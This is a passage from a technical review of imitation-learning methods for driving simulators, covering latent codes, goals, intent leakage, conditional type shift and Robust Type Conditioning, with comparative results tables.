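In practice, the prior's codes matched the encoder's imperfectly. Datres and colleagues compared paths decoded from each, averaged over all four navigation tasks. For one pooled method, 72% of paths from the encoder's codes were valid, but only 57% of those from the prior's codes. The CVAE did worse with the encoder's codes, at 65%, but better with the prior's, at 61%. The pooled method's results also depended on extra measures to keep the codes well spread. Without them, its gap between the two rates on the 16-route tasks grew to 57 percentage points, compared with 5 for the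 CVAE.

The problem was worse on Push-T, where the right action depends on the camera image. Datres and colleagues trained another pooled method with three different priors, and each time the decoder reproduced demonstrations about equally well from the encoder's codes. With a fixed Gaussian prior, the robot scored 0.0004 out of 1. A prior that took the image as input raised the score to 0.44, and matching the codes to the prior separately for different images raised it to 0.75.

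For a simulated road user, the prior also determines how often each manoeuvre occurs. If a learned prior at the 70/30 junction had a mean of 0.3 instead of zero, and the decoder still switched at 0.52, left turns would rise from 30% to 41% of rollouts. The navigation tasks could not show whether a policy reproduces uneven frequencies, because all their modes were equally common.

### Rewarding codes that behaviour reveals

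InfoGAIL has no encoder that sees the recorded future. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, gave a GAIL policy a random code c, fixed for the whole rollout, and trained a classifier Q to guess the code from the policy's states and actions. The policy earns an extra reward when the guess is right. To the usual adversarial objective, InfoGAIL adds a weighted reward for

L_I = E[ log Q(c | s, a) ] + H(c)

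where H(c) is the entropy of the codes. With two equally likely codes, L_I is zero if the classifier can only guess and log 2 if it is always right. Without this reward, the policy could ignore the code.

They tested it in a racing simulator, where the policy drove from camera images. In one task, the human driver took a bend in the inside or outside lane. In the other, the driver overtook a car on the left or right. Each task had 80 demonstrations, which were not labelled by manoeuvre. By the end of training, each code produced one manoeuvre, with a few exceptions. On the overtaking task, the classifier assigned 81.9% of the recorded state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 50% for chance and 90.8% for a network trained on labelled data.

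Plain GAIL passed the other car on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to a discriminator that receives only one state and action at a time. The policy could match many state-action pairs from both kinds of demonstration in one rollout, although no person had driven that way.

InfoGAIL can separate modes that the policy already produces, but its extra reward does not bring back lost ones. Suppose the policy always goes straight at the junction, but drives slightly left of centre in its lane under one code and slightly right of centre under the other. The classifier then identifies every code and L_I reaches its maximum, even though the policy never turns left. Igl and colleagues make this criticism of information-based methods in general. An autoencoder has a stricter training objective, because its decoder must reproduce the recorded left turns.

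The extra reward can also distort frequencies. With two equally likely codes, a policy could go straight 70% of the time by always going straight under the first code and 40% of the time under the second. If manoeuvre is the only difference between the codes, L_I is then 0.27. Always turning left under the second code raises L_I to 0.69 but changes the split to 50/50. The discriminator pushes the split back towards 70/30, so the outcome depends on how the two rewards are weighted. More codes, some sharing a manoeuvre, would make the right split easier to represent, but the extra reward would still favour visible differences between them.

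Igl and colleagues compared these methods on WOMD, starting from model-based GAIL. Adding the InfoGAIL reward barely changed minADE, from 1.34 metres to 1.29 with continuous codes and 1.35 with discrete ones. Adding an autoencoder lowered it to 1.12 metres, but collisions rose sharply because the codes also contained information about future events. In a simpler test, where the expert chose one of two goals 75% of the time, the InfoGAIL reward worsened task performance and did not bring the policy's goal frequencies closer to the expert's. These results are consistent with the criticism, though the driving experiment does not show which manoeuvres were missing.

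### An autoencoder with a discriminator

Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, combined the two approaches. They first trained a variational autoencoder on whole demonstrations. They then repeatedly encoded a demonstration, ran the policy with the resulting code, and trained a discriminator, which also received the code, to distinguish the rollout from that demonstration.

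At the junction, this would mean comparing a rollout that has a left-turn code with left turns only. A policy that went straight under that code would be easy to detect, even if going straight was realistic in general. If the code removes most of the ambiguity, each comparison involves only one mode, so mode-seeking training has no other modes to drop. The second stage also keeps the autoencoder's policy and learns a correction to it, so the policy does not have to discover left turns by trial and error.

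The main test used 1,200 demonstrations from 60 controllers that moved a simulated two-legged walker forwards and backwards at various speeds. The autoencoder alone imitated some demonstrations but was generally unreliable. GAIL alone blended different gaits and produced much less variety. The combined method matched the demonstrated speeds more closely than the autoencoder did. On a humanoid with six walking styles, the adversarial stage also greatly reduced falls.

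The evidence for reliability is stronger than the evidence for variety, which Wang and colleagues showed mainly in videos. They took the codes for their measurements from known demonstrations, so they tested whether the policy could imitate a given example. A simulator has to draw its own codes and produce each behaviour at the right rate, and they did not measure how well the policy does this.

Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* that existing latent-variable methods still did not imitate individual modes properly. They proposed a model without an encoder and again combined it with GAIL to make it more robust.

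### Latent variables in traffic

*TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021), from Uber's self-driving unit, applied the CVAE to simulated traffic. It gave each road user its own code, meant to represent whatever the scene doesn't determine about that road user's goal, style and interactions with others. The networks exchange information between road users, and the decoder uses all the codes together to produce one joint plan. If two cars meet at a narrow gap, the plan can therefore have one car wait while the other goes.

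Every half second, the simulator draws new codes from a prior that depends on the map and recent motion. The decoder plans five seconds ahead, but the simulator carries out only the first half second. Training also runs in closed loop, for 12 seconds. For the first eight, the codes come from an encoder that takes the recorded future as input, and the loss is the CVAE loss above. For the last four, the codes come from the prior, and training relies on a penalty for collisions because there is no recording to match.

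Suo and colleagues used 6,500 recordings of city traffic, each 25 seconds long, and generated 15 rollouts from each starting situation. The table includes a version of their model trained in open loop without the collision penalty. Rule violations are driving off the road and running red lights, and the violation rate in real traffic was 1.26%. Spread is the distance between the two most different rollouts that broke no traffic rules.

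| Simulator | Road users in collisions | Rule violations | Error of closest rollout | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 1.19% | 0.25% | 3.03 m | 4.01 m |
| Adversarial imitation | 10.05% | 8.34% | 1.19 m | 4.89 m |
| TrafficSim, open-loop training | 2.32% | 3.43% | 0.99 m | 2.40 m |
| TrafficSim | 0.50% | 2.77% | 0.57 m | 2.50 m |

TrafficSim came closest to the recordings and had the fewest collisions. But the open-loop version has the same kind of latent variable and did much worse, so much of the improvement came from the training method. Suo and colleagues did not test a version without the latent variable. They also did not measure how often each manoeuvre occurred, which is hard to infer from a low error for the closest of 15 rollouts. The simulators that later led WOSAC mostly use tokens, mixtures or flow models.

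TrafficSim's codes are also poorly suited to lasting traits such as impatience, because the model draws 24 codes for each road user in a 12-second rollout. InfoGAIL's single code per rollout would suit such traits better.

Igl and colleagues are also concerned that the prior draws each road user's code independently. In training, the codes of two cars at a gap come from the same recorded future, so they are consistent about which car goes first. Codes drawn from the prior may not be, and the decoder then receives a combination that did not occur in training. Igl and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may partly explain why the collision penalty helped, though adding it to closed-loop training lowered the share of road users in collisions only slightly, from 0.60% to 0.50%.

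## What do explicit goals add in a driving simulator?

The codes in a CVAE acquire meaning only during training. A developer can instead use a quantity that already has a meaning, such as where a driver is going. One policy draws a goal for each simulated driver, and a second policy drives towards it. At the 70/30 junction, the first policy would draw "turn left" for 30% of drivers, and the second would carry out the turn. The goal can be a route (a sequence of lanes to follow) or a position to reach.

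### Routes and pruning in Symphony

*Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a Waymo simulator that runs each scene several times in parallel and discards the least realistic runs. This greatly reduced collisions but also removed some manoeuvres. Routes, given as explicit goals, were meant to restore those manoeuvres.

1. The simulator lists the routes open to a driver by following every branch of the lane map from the driver's current lane. A network gives each route a probability, for up to 200 routes, and draws one. In training, it learns to predict the route closest to the path the recorded driver took.
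2. A driving policy receives the scene and the route, and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. The cloned version picks from a grid of 147 combinations of acceleration and steering, so it can hold several modes even without a route.
3. The simulator runs 16 copies of the scene in parallel, all with the same routes. A discriminator scores how artificial each simulated vehicle looks at each step. A copy's total is the sum of its vehicles' worst scores.
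4. Every two seconds, the simulator deletes the eight copies with the worst totals and duplicates the other eight.

This repeated pruning is called beam search. Training also uses it, with four copies. The cloned policy learns from both the recordings and the runs kept after pruning, which reduces covariate shift.

Without routes, pruning can easily remove a whole manoeuvre. Suppose that 11 of the 16 copies go straight at the junction and five turn left, and that the policy is slightly clumsier in turns. All five left turns may then be among the worst eight, even if they look realistic, and the simulator replaces them with copies of cars going straight. The losses also accumulate, and after four rounds all 16 copies may descend from a single one.

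When the simulator uses routes, it samples one, such as "turn left", before the search begins, and every copy has to follow it. The discriminator can select the best left turn but cannot replace it with a car going straight, so over many searches about 30% of drivers still turn left. Pruning can still reduce variety in whatever the route leaves open. For example, if the discriminator scores hesitant left turns as less realistic than confident ones, pruning will remove the hesitant drivers.

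Pruning also deletes actions based on what happened up to two seconds later, including what the replayed cars did, so the simulated drivers may seem to foresee events. Igl and colleagues accept this because they aim to generate realistic variations on a recorded scene. In a safety test, however, a simulated driver who avoids a crash through hindsight could make the vehicle under test look safer than it is.

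### The missing right turns

They trained the simulator on 1.1 million segments of Waymo's own recordings and tested it on 10,000 others. In each ten-second test, the policy controlled the Waymo vehicle and one other, while the remaining road users replayed their recorded paths. They also used a subset of WOMD, with 58,100 segments for training and 6,400 for testing. Each result is an average over 16 rollouts per segment and five training runs.

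The table shows the cloned policy with and without each addition. Curvature divergence, given in thousandths, compares the bends that simulated and real drivers take where lanes branch. The closest-rollout error is minADE computed for both simulated vehicles together.

| Cloned policy | Collisions (Waymo data) | Closest-rollout error (Waymo data) | Curvature divergence (Waymo data) | Collisions (WOMD) | Curvature divergence (WOMD) |
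|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 16.65% | 2.16 m | 2.82 | 24.65% | 1.32 |
| With routes | 17.25% | 2.01 m | 1.38 | 23.27% | 3.50 |
| With pruning | 1.84% | 2.07 m | 5.28 | 4.94% | 5.84 |
| With both | 1.80% | 1.96 m | 1.24 | 4.86% | 2.82 |

On Waymo's own data, pruning removed almost 90% of the collisions but nearly doubled the curvature divergence. The curvature histograms show that the pruned simulator made too few right turns. Adding routes restored the right turns without changing the collision rate. Routes without pruning also improved the curvature match but did not reduce collisions, so pruning and routes solve separate problems.

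The closest-rollout error, which depends little on how often a manoeuvre occurs, did not reflect the loss of right turns. It fell slightly, probably because pruning made the remaining rollouts more accurate.

The WOMD results are less clear. Pruning again raised the curvature divergence, and adding routes to the pruned simulator again lowered it, from 5.84 to 2.82. But the cloned policy alone matched best, and adding routes to it without pruning made the match worse. The three WOMD values other than the cloned policy's all have standard errors above 1, so the reduction from adding routes to the pruned simulator is only about twice its own standard error, compared with about 3.5 times on Waymo's data.

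WOMD had far fewer training segments, and Waymo had selected them for interactions. Either could explain the difference. Igl and colleagues may also have added noise by choosing the final version of each model based on which had the fewest collisions and road departures on 200 validation segments, without considering variety.

Adding routes to the pruned simulator increased collisions in harder tests on Waymo's data. In 20-second rollouts, it lowered the curvature divergence from 4.90 to 2.69 but raised collisions from 6.05% to 7.76%. With eight simulated vehicles instead of two, adding routes lowered the divergence from 2.76 to 0.96 but raised collisions from 4.17% to 5.18%. Collisions probably rose because pruning can no longer avoid a difficult manoeuvre by switching to an easier one.

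### Positions as goals in BITS

Nvidia's *BITS* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses short-term positions as goals instead of routes. One network divides a map of the area around a car into small cells and gives each cell a probability of being the car's next goal. Training uses cross-entropy, which avoids averaging the goals. A second, deterministic network returns one path for each sampled goal, because Xu and colleagues found that a nearby goal largely determines the path.

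BITS then uses another network to predict where the surrounding cars will go, and a hand-written cost function to penalise predicted collisions and driving off the road. The simulator carries out the path with the lowest cost.

Unlike the search in Symphony, this filter compares paths with different goals. If a left turn would bring the car close to a predicted oncoming vehicle, the filter can choose the path straight on, so it can change how often each manoeuvre occurs. It penalises only paths that break at least one of the two rules, so it has an effect only where BITS predicts a violation.

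Xu and colleagues tested the simulator on 100 scenes from each of two datasets, simulating every vehicle for 20 seconds. The Lyft data contain 1,000 hours of driving along one route in Palo Alto, and nuScenes contains 5.5 hours from Boston and Singapore. The filter cut the collision rate from 22.4% to 8.7% on Lyft and from 13.8% to 5.7% on nuScenes. It also raised their diversity score from 16.8 to 22.9 on Lyft and from 6.4 to 8.4 on nuScenes.

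Like CPD, the diversity score measures only the spread between runs of the same scene, so the higher score does not show that BITS reproduced the right mix of behaviour. On Lyft, the simulated speeds were closest to the recorded ones when BITS always took its most likely goal. The distance between the two speed distributions was 0.76 in that case, compared with 1.86 when it sampled goals and 1.96 when it also filtered them.

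The collision rates are also hard to judge. The recordings themselves have collision rates of 17.5% on Lyft and 11.4% on nuScenes, mostly because the boxes drawn around vehicles are imprecise. BITS has lower rates than those measured in the recordings, but these data don't show whether it collides more or less often than the real drivers did.

### What a route leaves out

A route specifies where a driver goes, but not how attentive or hurried the driver is. Of two drivers with the same left-turn route, one may take a four-second gap in the oncoming traffic while the other waits for an eight-second gap. A simulator could send exactly 30% of drivers left and still make them all equally patient.

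In the 2023 paper that defined distributional realism, Igl and colleagues tested this on WOMD. They compared an adversarial policy with and without Symphony's routes, leaving out the pruning, and used each simulated car's distance from its starting point as an indicator of driving style. With routes, the curvature divergence fell from 1.32 to 0.97, but the divergence for distance travelled rose from 3.81 to 6.44. Results varied so much across the 20 training runs that the fall could easily be due to chance. The rise is about twice its standard error, so routes did not help with style and may have made it worse.

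A goal position contains more information about pace, because a driver who hurries gets further in the same time. But a slow driver and one who waited at a red light both end up close to the start, and the position alone cannot distinguish them. Igl and colleagues criticise BITS for this reason, and argue that its filter hides the problem while biasing the behaviour. They prefer types learned from the data, which can represent driving style as well as destination.

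A newer approach keeps the goal interpretable but makes it describe style. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, give each driver four numbers, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. They calculate a score for each from penalties along the recorded path, such as coming close to another vehicle, and subtract the average for similar scenes, so that a driver on an empty motorway does not count as especially careful. During training, the driver's code is

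λ = μ₀ + G + η

where G contains the four standardised scores, μ₀ is the population average and η is Gaussian noise. A flow model learns to generate driving that fits the code, and a developer can then set any of the four numbers and leave the rest open.

Raising or lowering the speed and acceleration numbers changed the simulated driving steadily in the intended direction. Safety was harder to control, because few recorded drivers come near a collision. An earlier version scored only drivers within a fixed distance of danger. Control improved greatly when every driver received a score that faded with distance. Lu and colleagues warn that a simulator can score well by driving unnaturally, for example by stalling, and they do not claim that the code recovers what a driver wanted. A low safety score does not necessarily mean the driver was careless, because a close pass can be the other driver's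 fault.

### From variety to control

Since Symphony, researchers have increasingly used goals to produce a chosen scenario. *MixSim* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy to follow a given route while reacting to other traffic. A developer can keep the recorded routes or change them, and *MixSim* also searched for routes that lead to a collision. Such a search can find possible failures of the vehicle under test, but it can't estimate how often they would happen, because it ignores how often real drivers choose those routes.

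Many recent simulators, including SMART, have no explicit goals, but developers can add them afterwards. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) did this with reinforcement learning, rewarding SMART for realism and for passing within two metres of a given point. Because few rollouts reach a difficult goal, it also used the endpoints of the simulator's best rollouts as extra goals.

With the recorded endpoints as goals, the best version missed 9.2% of them, compared with 16.6% for a simulator that received no goals. Its realism score fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819. From one starting scene, it made a U-turn or a left turn depending on the goal point it was given. The developer chooses the goals in this system, so the mix of manoeuvres is only as realistic as those goals.

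Realistic goals can come from the recording. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), each simulated road user aims for its last recorded position. This reproduces the recorded mix of destinations, but it also fixes how far each driver tries to get in nine seconds, even if the vehicle under test now blocks the way.

In *ECoSim*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of control to existing simulators: a sketched path, a learned code and a written instruction. For SMART, one of these simulators, sketches taken from the recorded future reduced the error of the closest rollout from 1.50 to 0.26 metres, while written instructions reduced it only to 1.35. The gap is unsurprising, because an instruction such as "turn left at the intersection" leaves the exact path open. When they asked for a different manoeuvre from the recorded one, the car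 carried it out in about 70% of rollouts with either sketches or written instructions.

Sketches raised the collision rate in that test from 5.6% to 8.4%, while with text it was 5.2%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when an instruction conflicts with the surrounding traffic, the simulator may follow the instruction even if this makes the behaviour less realistic and less safe.

Some systems first turn language into positions. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) uses a language model and a constraint solver to plan how other road users move around a vehicle under test, which it does not control. The comparison simulator, ProSim, accepts text but could not handle arbitrary prompts, so it received the planned position four seconds ahead instead of text.

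### When other drivers know the goal

A simulated driver's goal should be private. If one car has an instruction to cut in late, the car behind should brake when the first car starts to move across, and no earlier. Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026), in *CaFe*, found that simulators often break this rule, and call the fault intent leakage. They define a simulator without leakage as one in which, for every road user i,

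p(xᵢ | c, ξ, C) = p(xᵢ | c, ξ, Cᵢ)

Here xᵢ is road user i's next movement, c is everything observable so far, ξ is the simulator's random numbers, C is the full set of instructions, and Cᵢ is the instructions for road user i. Other road users' instructions can then affect road user i only through movements that have already happened.

To measure leakage, they ran each scene twice with the same random numbers. In the second run, they gave no instructions, but the cars that had been instructed in the first run repeated their movements exactly. The other drivers saw those cars make the same movements both times, so any difference in how the other drivers behaved had to come from leakage.

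When the simulator shared all instructions, leakage had moved 82.7% of nearby uninstructed road users by more than half a metre after eight seconds. The figure was 26.7% when each instruction went only to its own driver but the others could still access that driver's planned path, and 22.6% for ECoSim. In a safety test, a driver who brakes before a cut-in is visible may remove the danger the developer wanted to create.

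CaFe prevents this leakage by planning twice. One pass uses each driver's own instruction, and the other predicts everyone's movements without any instructions. Each driver is given its own plan from the first pass but only the predictions for everyone else. Leakage fell to zero, and the realism score was 0.7631, compared with 0.7628 for the version that shared planned paths.

The instructions had little effect on timing. Cars began the requested behaviour within a second of the intended moment in 40.8% of cases, compared with 38.0% when the simulator received no language. Tung and colleagues tested only written instructions, so it is still unknown whether goal points and routes leak in the same way.

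## Why can a sampled intention make a simulated driver run a red light?

A simulated driver can run a red light if its type encodes when a recorded driver set off and the policy has learned to act on that timing instead of on the light. A type is a latent variable meant to hold a driver's own goal, style or attentiveness. In training, an encoder infers the type from the driver's recorded future, which also reflects events outside the driver's control. If a car waited three seconds for a green light and then turned left, its type may encode both the left turn and the three-second wait for the light to change. The policy can then reproduce the recording without using the light.

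During simulation, there is no recorded future, so the simulator draws the type from the prior. A random destination does no harm, because a driver can want to turn left whatever the light does. But a random time for the light to change is usually wrong, so the driver may set off while the light is still red. Igl and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that defined distributional realism, call this mismatch conditional type shift. Each type may be as common as it was in training, but it no longer fits the situation.

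### Two codes for the same recordings

Igl and colleagues reduce the problem to one decision at a traffic light, which is red or green with equal probability. An attentive driver stops at red and goes at green, but with probability ε the driver is inattentive and does the opposite. The encoder receives the light's colour and the driver's action and returns a code of 0 or 1. The policy receives the light's colour and the code and must reproduce the action.

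The model can learn to copy the recorded action into the code, with 0 for "stop" and 1 for "go". The policy then reproduces every recording perfectly by following the code and ignoring the light. In simulation, the code is drawn from the prior, which gives each value half the time because drivers stop and go equally often overall. The simulated driver therefore runs half of all red lights.

The code could instead record only whether the driver was attentive, with 0 if the action fits the light and 1 if it doesn't. The policy then has to use the light as well as the code, and it also reproduces every recording perfectly. In use, the prior draws a 1 with probability ε, whatever the colour of the light, so simulated drivers make mistakes exactly as often as real ones. With ε at 2%, the results are:

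| | Recorded drivers | Code copies the action | Code records attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at red | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Stop at green | 2% | 50% | 2% |

If no driver is ever inattentive, a policy that uses the action code never trains on a red light paired with a code for "go", so its response to that pair depends on how the network generalises. With ε at 2%, the pair does occur in training, but only when a driver ran the light, so the policy learns to go. In use, the pair occurs at half of all red lights.

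Igl and colleagues say that autoencoder training does not prevent such leaks, but in this small model the usual penalty on information in the code discourages them, because the attentiveness code needs only 0.10 nats and the action code needs 0.69. Ideal training would therefore produce the attentiveness code. Real training may not, since copying an action is easier than relating it to a scene. A leak can also improve the reconstruction when the recorded state omits the colour of the light, as it often does in WOMD, because a code containing the moment of departure may then be the only input that explains why the car moved off.

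### The theorem

The paper also proves a more general result. Let S be the state (here, the light), A the recorded action and G the type inferred in training. Let A′ be the simulated action and G′ the type drawn from the prior. H(A | G) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the type is known, and I(S; A) is the information that the state gives about the action. The theorem has two main conditions:

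- H(A | G) < I(S; A). The type gives more information about the action than the state leaves open, so some of that information must duplicate what the state already shows.
- H(A′ | G′) = H(A | G). The type determines the action as closely in use as it did in training, so the policy still relies on it.

Under these conditions, the state gives less information about the simulated action than about the recorded one. A short chain shows why:

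I(S; A′) ≤ H(A′ | G′) = H(A | G) < I(S; A)

The first step holds because the prior draws the type independently of the state, so the state can explain only the variation in the action that the type does not explain. Igl and colleagues also assume perfect reconstruction in training, but this chain of steps does not require that assumption.

With ε at 2%, the light gives 0.60 nats of information about a recorded driver's action. The action code leaves no uncertainty about that action, so it meets the first condition, and in use the light gives no information about what the simulated driver does. The attentiveness code leaves 0.69 nats of uncertainty, because an attentive driver may stop or go. That is more than 0.60, so the theorem does not apply to this code.

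The second condition is an assumption about how the network responds to combinations that were rare or absent in training. The conclusion would not apply to a network that happened to follow the light whenever the light and the code conflicted. The theorem therefore shows what happens if a policy keeps relying on a leaked type, but not how often trained policies do so.

### Longer rollouts and other road users

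In a rollout, the state at each step also depends on the driver's type, because an impatient driver soon reaches a different position from a patient one. The first step of the proof, which requires state and type to be independent, therefore fails. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that time complicates the theory, but argue that the same problem arises if "the light" stands for everything in the environment that has yet to happen.

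Suppose a light turns green after one to eight seconds, with each whole number equally likely, and the type contains the second at which the recorded car set off. If the policy follows a random type, it sets off too early in 44% of rollouts, too late in another 44%, and at the right time in only one in eight. Conditioning the prior on the current scene does not help, because the light is red at the start of every rollout.

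Drawing a new type every half second, as TrafficSim does, would make a wrong type short-lived, but at the cost of lasting traits.

Some reinforcement learning policies receive a desired outcome as an input and imitate the recordings that achieved it. They have the same weakness, because some of those recordings achieved the outcome by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling task in which such policies fail even with infinite data. More recordings would not fix the action code either, because it already reproduces the existing ones perfectly.

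*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) proposes a condition that covers every step of a long task. In the notation used here, it is

I(sₜ₊₁; z | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 for every t

Here z is the type, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Given everything up to the latest action, the type must not help predict what the environment does next. The method applies the same condition to rewards. A type can therefore encode that a driver is inattentive, but not that the light changes after three seconds. The condition defines exactly what a type may contain in a long rollout, but it does not show how badly a policy performs when the type violates the condition.

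Each driver's environment includes the other drivers, so separately drawn types can also clash with each other, as TrafficSim's codes can at a narrow gap. A simulator could draw the types of all its own drivers together to keep them compatible, but it cannot do this for the vehicle under test, whose future actions are unknown when the rollout starts.

### Robust Type Conditioning

Igl and colleagues propose Robust Type Conditioning (RTC), which trains the policy with random types as well as inferred ones. It splits each batch of recordings in two.

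1. For one part, the encoder infers each type from the recorded future. The policy generates a rollout with that type, and a reconstruction loss penalises any difference from the recording. This part also includes the penalty on information in the type and an adversarial loss.
2. For the other part, the prior draws the types. The recorded driver may have had a different type, so the recording is not a valid target and there is no reconstruction loss. Training uses only the adversarial loss, which comes from a discriminator as in GAIL.

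The full loss is

L = E_inferred[ L_rec + β L_KL + λ L_adv ] + E_random[ λ L_adv ]

where L_rec is the reconstruction loss, L_KL is the penalty that keeps the encoder's types and the prior close together, L_adv is the adversarial loss, and β and λ are weights.

If training used only inferred types, the policy would rarely be given a type that contradicts the scene, so it would learn little about responding to the light. Adding an adversarial loss would not change this, because rollouts from inferred types already look like the recordings. If training used only random types, nothing would connect a type to a recorded behaviour, so the policy could ignore its type and drop modes, as ordinary adversarial imitation can.

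In the traffic-light model, a policy with the action code runs half of all red lights when its types are drawn at random, while recorded drivers run 2%. The best discriminator for those rollouts would score running a red light at 0.04 and stopping at 0.66. The policy can therefore reduce its adversarial loss by stopping at red even when its code is "go". But then it can't reproduce the few recorded drivers who ran the light, so the reconstruction loss is lower with a code that identifies them. The attentiveness code does this and also keeps the adversarial loss low.

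The ideal training data would show what each recorded driver would have done if the light had behaved differently. Since no recording shows this, Igl and colleagues rely on the policy to approximate it by generalising, and use the adversarial loss to improve the policy further. But the loss's discriminator examines one state and action at a time, so it can directly detect a car running a red light only if the state includes the light's colour. Otherwise, it has to rely on indirect signs, such as the car coming close to cross traffic.

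### The double-goal test

The first test combines a choice with events the agent does not control. The expert starts at the centre of a plane and moves towards one of two slowly drifting goals, whose starting positions and directions are random. It prefers the lower goal 75% of the time. The expert follows a curved path and redraws its choice during the first ten steps, so its early movements do not reveal the choice.

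A good policy should choose the lower goal as often as the expert does and stay close to whichever goal it chooses. Igl and colleagues compared the policy's and the expert's goal distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and measured closeness by counting the steps spent within 0.1 of a goal. They averaged the results over 20 training runs.

The naive hierarchy, an autoencoder trained only on inferred types, matched the expert's preference very well but was worse at reaching the goals. Its types probably encoded where a goal had moved as well as which one the expert chose. In new rollouts, the policy would then choose the right mix of lower and upper goals but head for places where the goals no longer were. RTC matched the expert's preference much better than the flat adversarial policy, which has no type, and stayed close to the goals for longer.

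### Collisions in recorded traffic

The second test used WOMD. Each policy controlled its cars about three times a second, while the other road users followed their recorded paths. Curvature divergence again reflects the choice of manoeuvre, and progress divergence, which is based on distance travelled, reflects driving style. Both are in thousandths, and lower values are better. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 training runs.

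| Policy | Collisions | Closest-rollout error | Curvature divergence | Progress divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 1.16% | – | – | – |
| Flat adversarial policy | 5.39 ± 0.68% | 1.34 ± 0.08 m | 1.32 ± 1.48 | 3.81 ± 1.29 |
| With Symphony's routes | 6.39 ± 0.95% | 1.40 ± 0.12 m | 0.97 ± 0.62 | 6.44 ± 5.25 |
| With InfoGAIL reward, continuous codes | 5.21 ± 0.37% | 1.29 ± 0.07 m | 1.24 ± 0.93 | 4.40 ± 1.47 |
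| With InfoGAIL reward, discrete codes | 4.82 ± 0.29% | 1.35 ± 0.11 m | 0.77 ± 0.44 | 4.01 ± 1.45 |
| Naive hierarchy | 35.08 ± 0.44% | 1.12 ± 0.01 m | 1.76 ± 2.05 | 2.54 ± 0.63 |
| RTC, continuous types | 4.23 ± 0.16% | 1.15 ± 0.10 m | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 2.17 ± 0.65 |
| RTC, discrete types | 4.21 ± 0.24% | 1.12 ± 0.10 m | 0.89 ± 0.66 | 2.56 ± 0.54 |

The naive hierarchy collided more than eight times as often as RTC, although its closest rollouts were about as accurate as RTC's and its progress divergence was also low. It generated varied behaviour, but often at the wrong moment. The naive hierarchy already included an adversarial loss on inferred types, so the main difference between the two methods is RTC's training on random types.

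RTC clearly improves on the flat policy in collisions and progress, where the differences are at least four standard errors. The curvature result is less certain, with a reduction of about 2.7 standard errors for continuous types and 1.2 for discrete types.

Igl and colleagues attribute the naive hierarchy's collisions to types that contained information about when to brake or set off. That is plausible, but the prior may instead have drawn types that the encoder never produced, a simpler fault that training on random types would also fix. Giving each driver a type inferred from a different recording would distinguish the two explanations, because the encoder would have produced every type but most would not fit the scene. Igl and colleagues also did not count red-light violations, so the traffic light is an illustration of the problem, not a measured result.

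RTC still collided 3.6 times as often as recorded traffic. Some of these collisions may be due to the replayed cars, which cannot give way, but every policy in the table had the same disadvantage. RTC could also score well on both divergences, which are computed over the whole dataset, and still perform manoeuvres in the wrong situations. Its prior draws a type without regard to the traffic, whereas a real driver may decide to turn off because the road ahead is blocked.

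### Evidence from goals

A recorded position can leak the same information as a learned type. *TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car whose recording ends while it waits at a red light. If the car's goal is its last recorded position, the policy learns that the car stopped because it had reached its goal. *TrafficBots* therefore extends the recorded path along the lane map and uses a stretch of lane further on as the destination, with no arrival time. The policy then has to learn that the car stopped for the light. Each driver also has a learned "personality", which stays fixed for the whole rollout.

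Replacing destinations with last recorded positions, and keeping each goal active after the car reached it, raised collisions from 11.5% to 15.1%. The share of vehicles that stood still for no reason rose from 19.1% to 23.3%, while red-light running rose only from 1.31% to 1.40%. These figures come from rollouts whose goals and personalities matched the recording, so they exclude any harm that random draws could add.

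Another comparison comes closer to testing type shift. Zhang and colleagues weakened the penalty that limits how much information the personality carries. With personalities inferred from the recorded future, the average distance from the recording fell from 0.80 to 0.47 metres. With personalities drawn from the prior, the error of the closest of six rollouts rose from 1.49 to 1.65 metres. They conclude that the personality had encoded the recorded future. Such a leak would produce this pattern, but so would a prior that failed to match the encoder's codes, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs.

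*TrafficBots V1.5* (2024) keeps the untimed destination for the same reason. This avoids one kind of leak, but the learned personality could still leak information instead.

### Later simulators

Most leading simulators now avoid fixing a driver's type for a whole rollout. Token and mixture simulators repeatedly sample new short movements, so a movement sampled at a red light can depend on the light, and the next can differ if the light changes.

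Future information can still enter through the training data. Lin and colleagues found this in mixtures trained on the model's own closest predictions. When they chose the closest component by comparing the next four seconds but carried out only the first half second, the choice depended on events that had not yet happened. A car's position could then partly reveal that it would brake three seconds later.

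For a mixture with six components, this lowered the score for interactions between road users from 0.805 to 0.775, although speeds and accelerations became more realistic. Comparing components over only the half second that the car would drive brought the interaction score back up to 0.810. The test covered only 150 scenes, but Lin and colleagues found a similar drop in a model with 2,048 components. They call the problem shortcut learning. It resembles conditional type shift, except that the leaked information is in the car's recent path instead of a type.

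Some newer simulators still use lasting types. *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (Lu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes NIVA, which gives each road user a driving style and one of six intentions. In training, NIVA infers both partly from the recorded future. In simulation, it draws them independently for each road user, which is the arrangement that Igl and colleagues warn about.

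NIVA nevertheless scored 0.754 on WOSAC, close to the 0.760 of the best simulator in its comparison. Its types may leak little, or the benchmark may have missed the leak because WOSAC did not yet count red-light violations. The paper does not compare inferred types with random ones, so it does not show which explanation is right.

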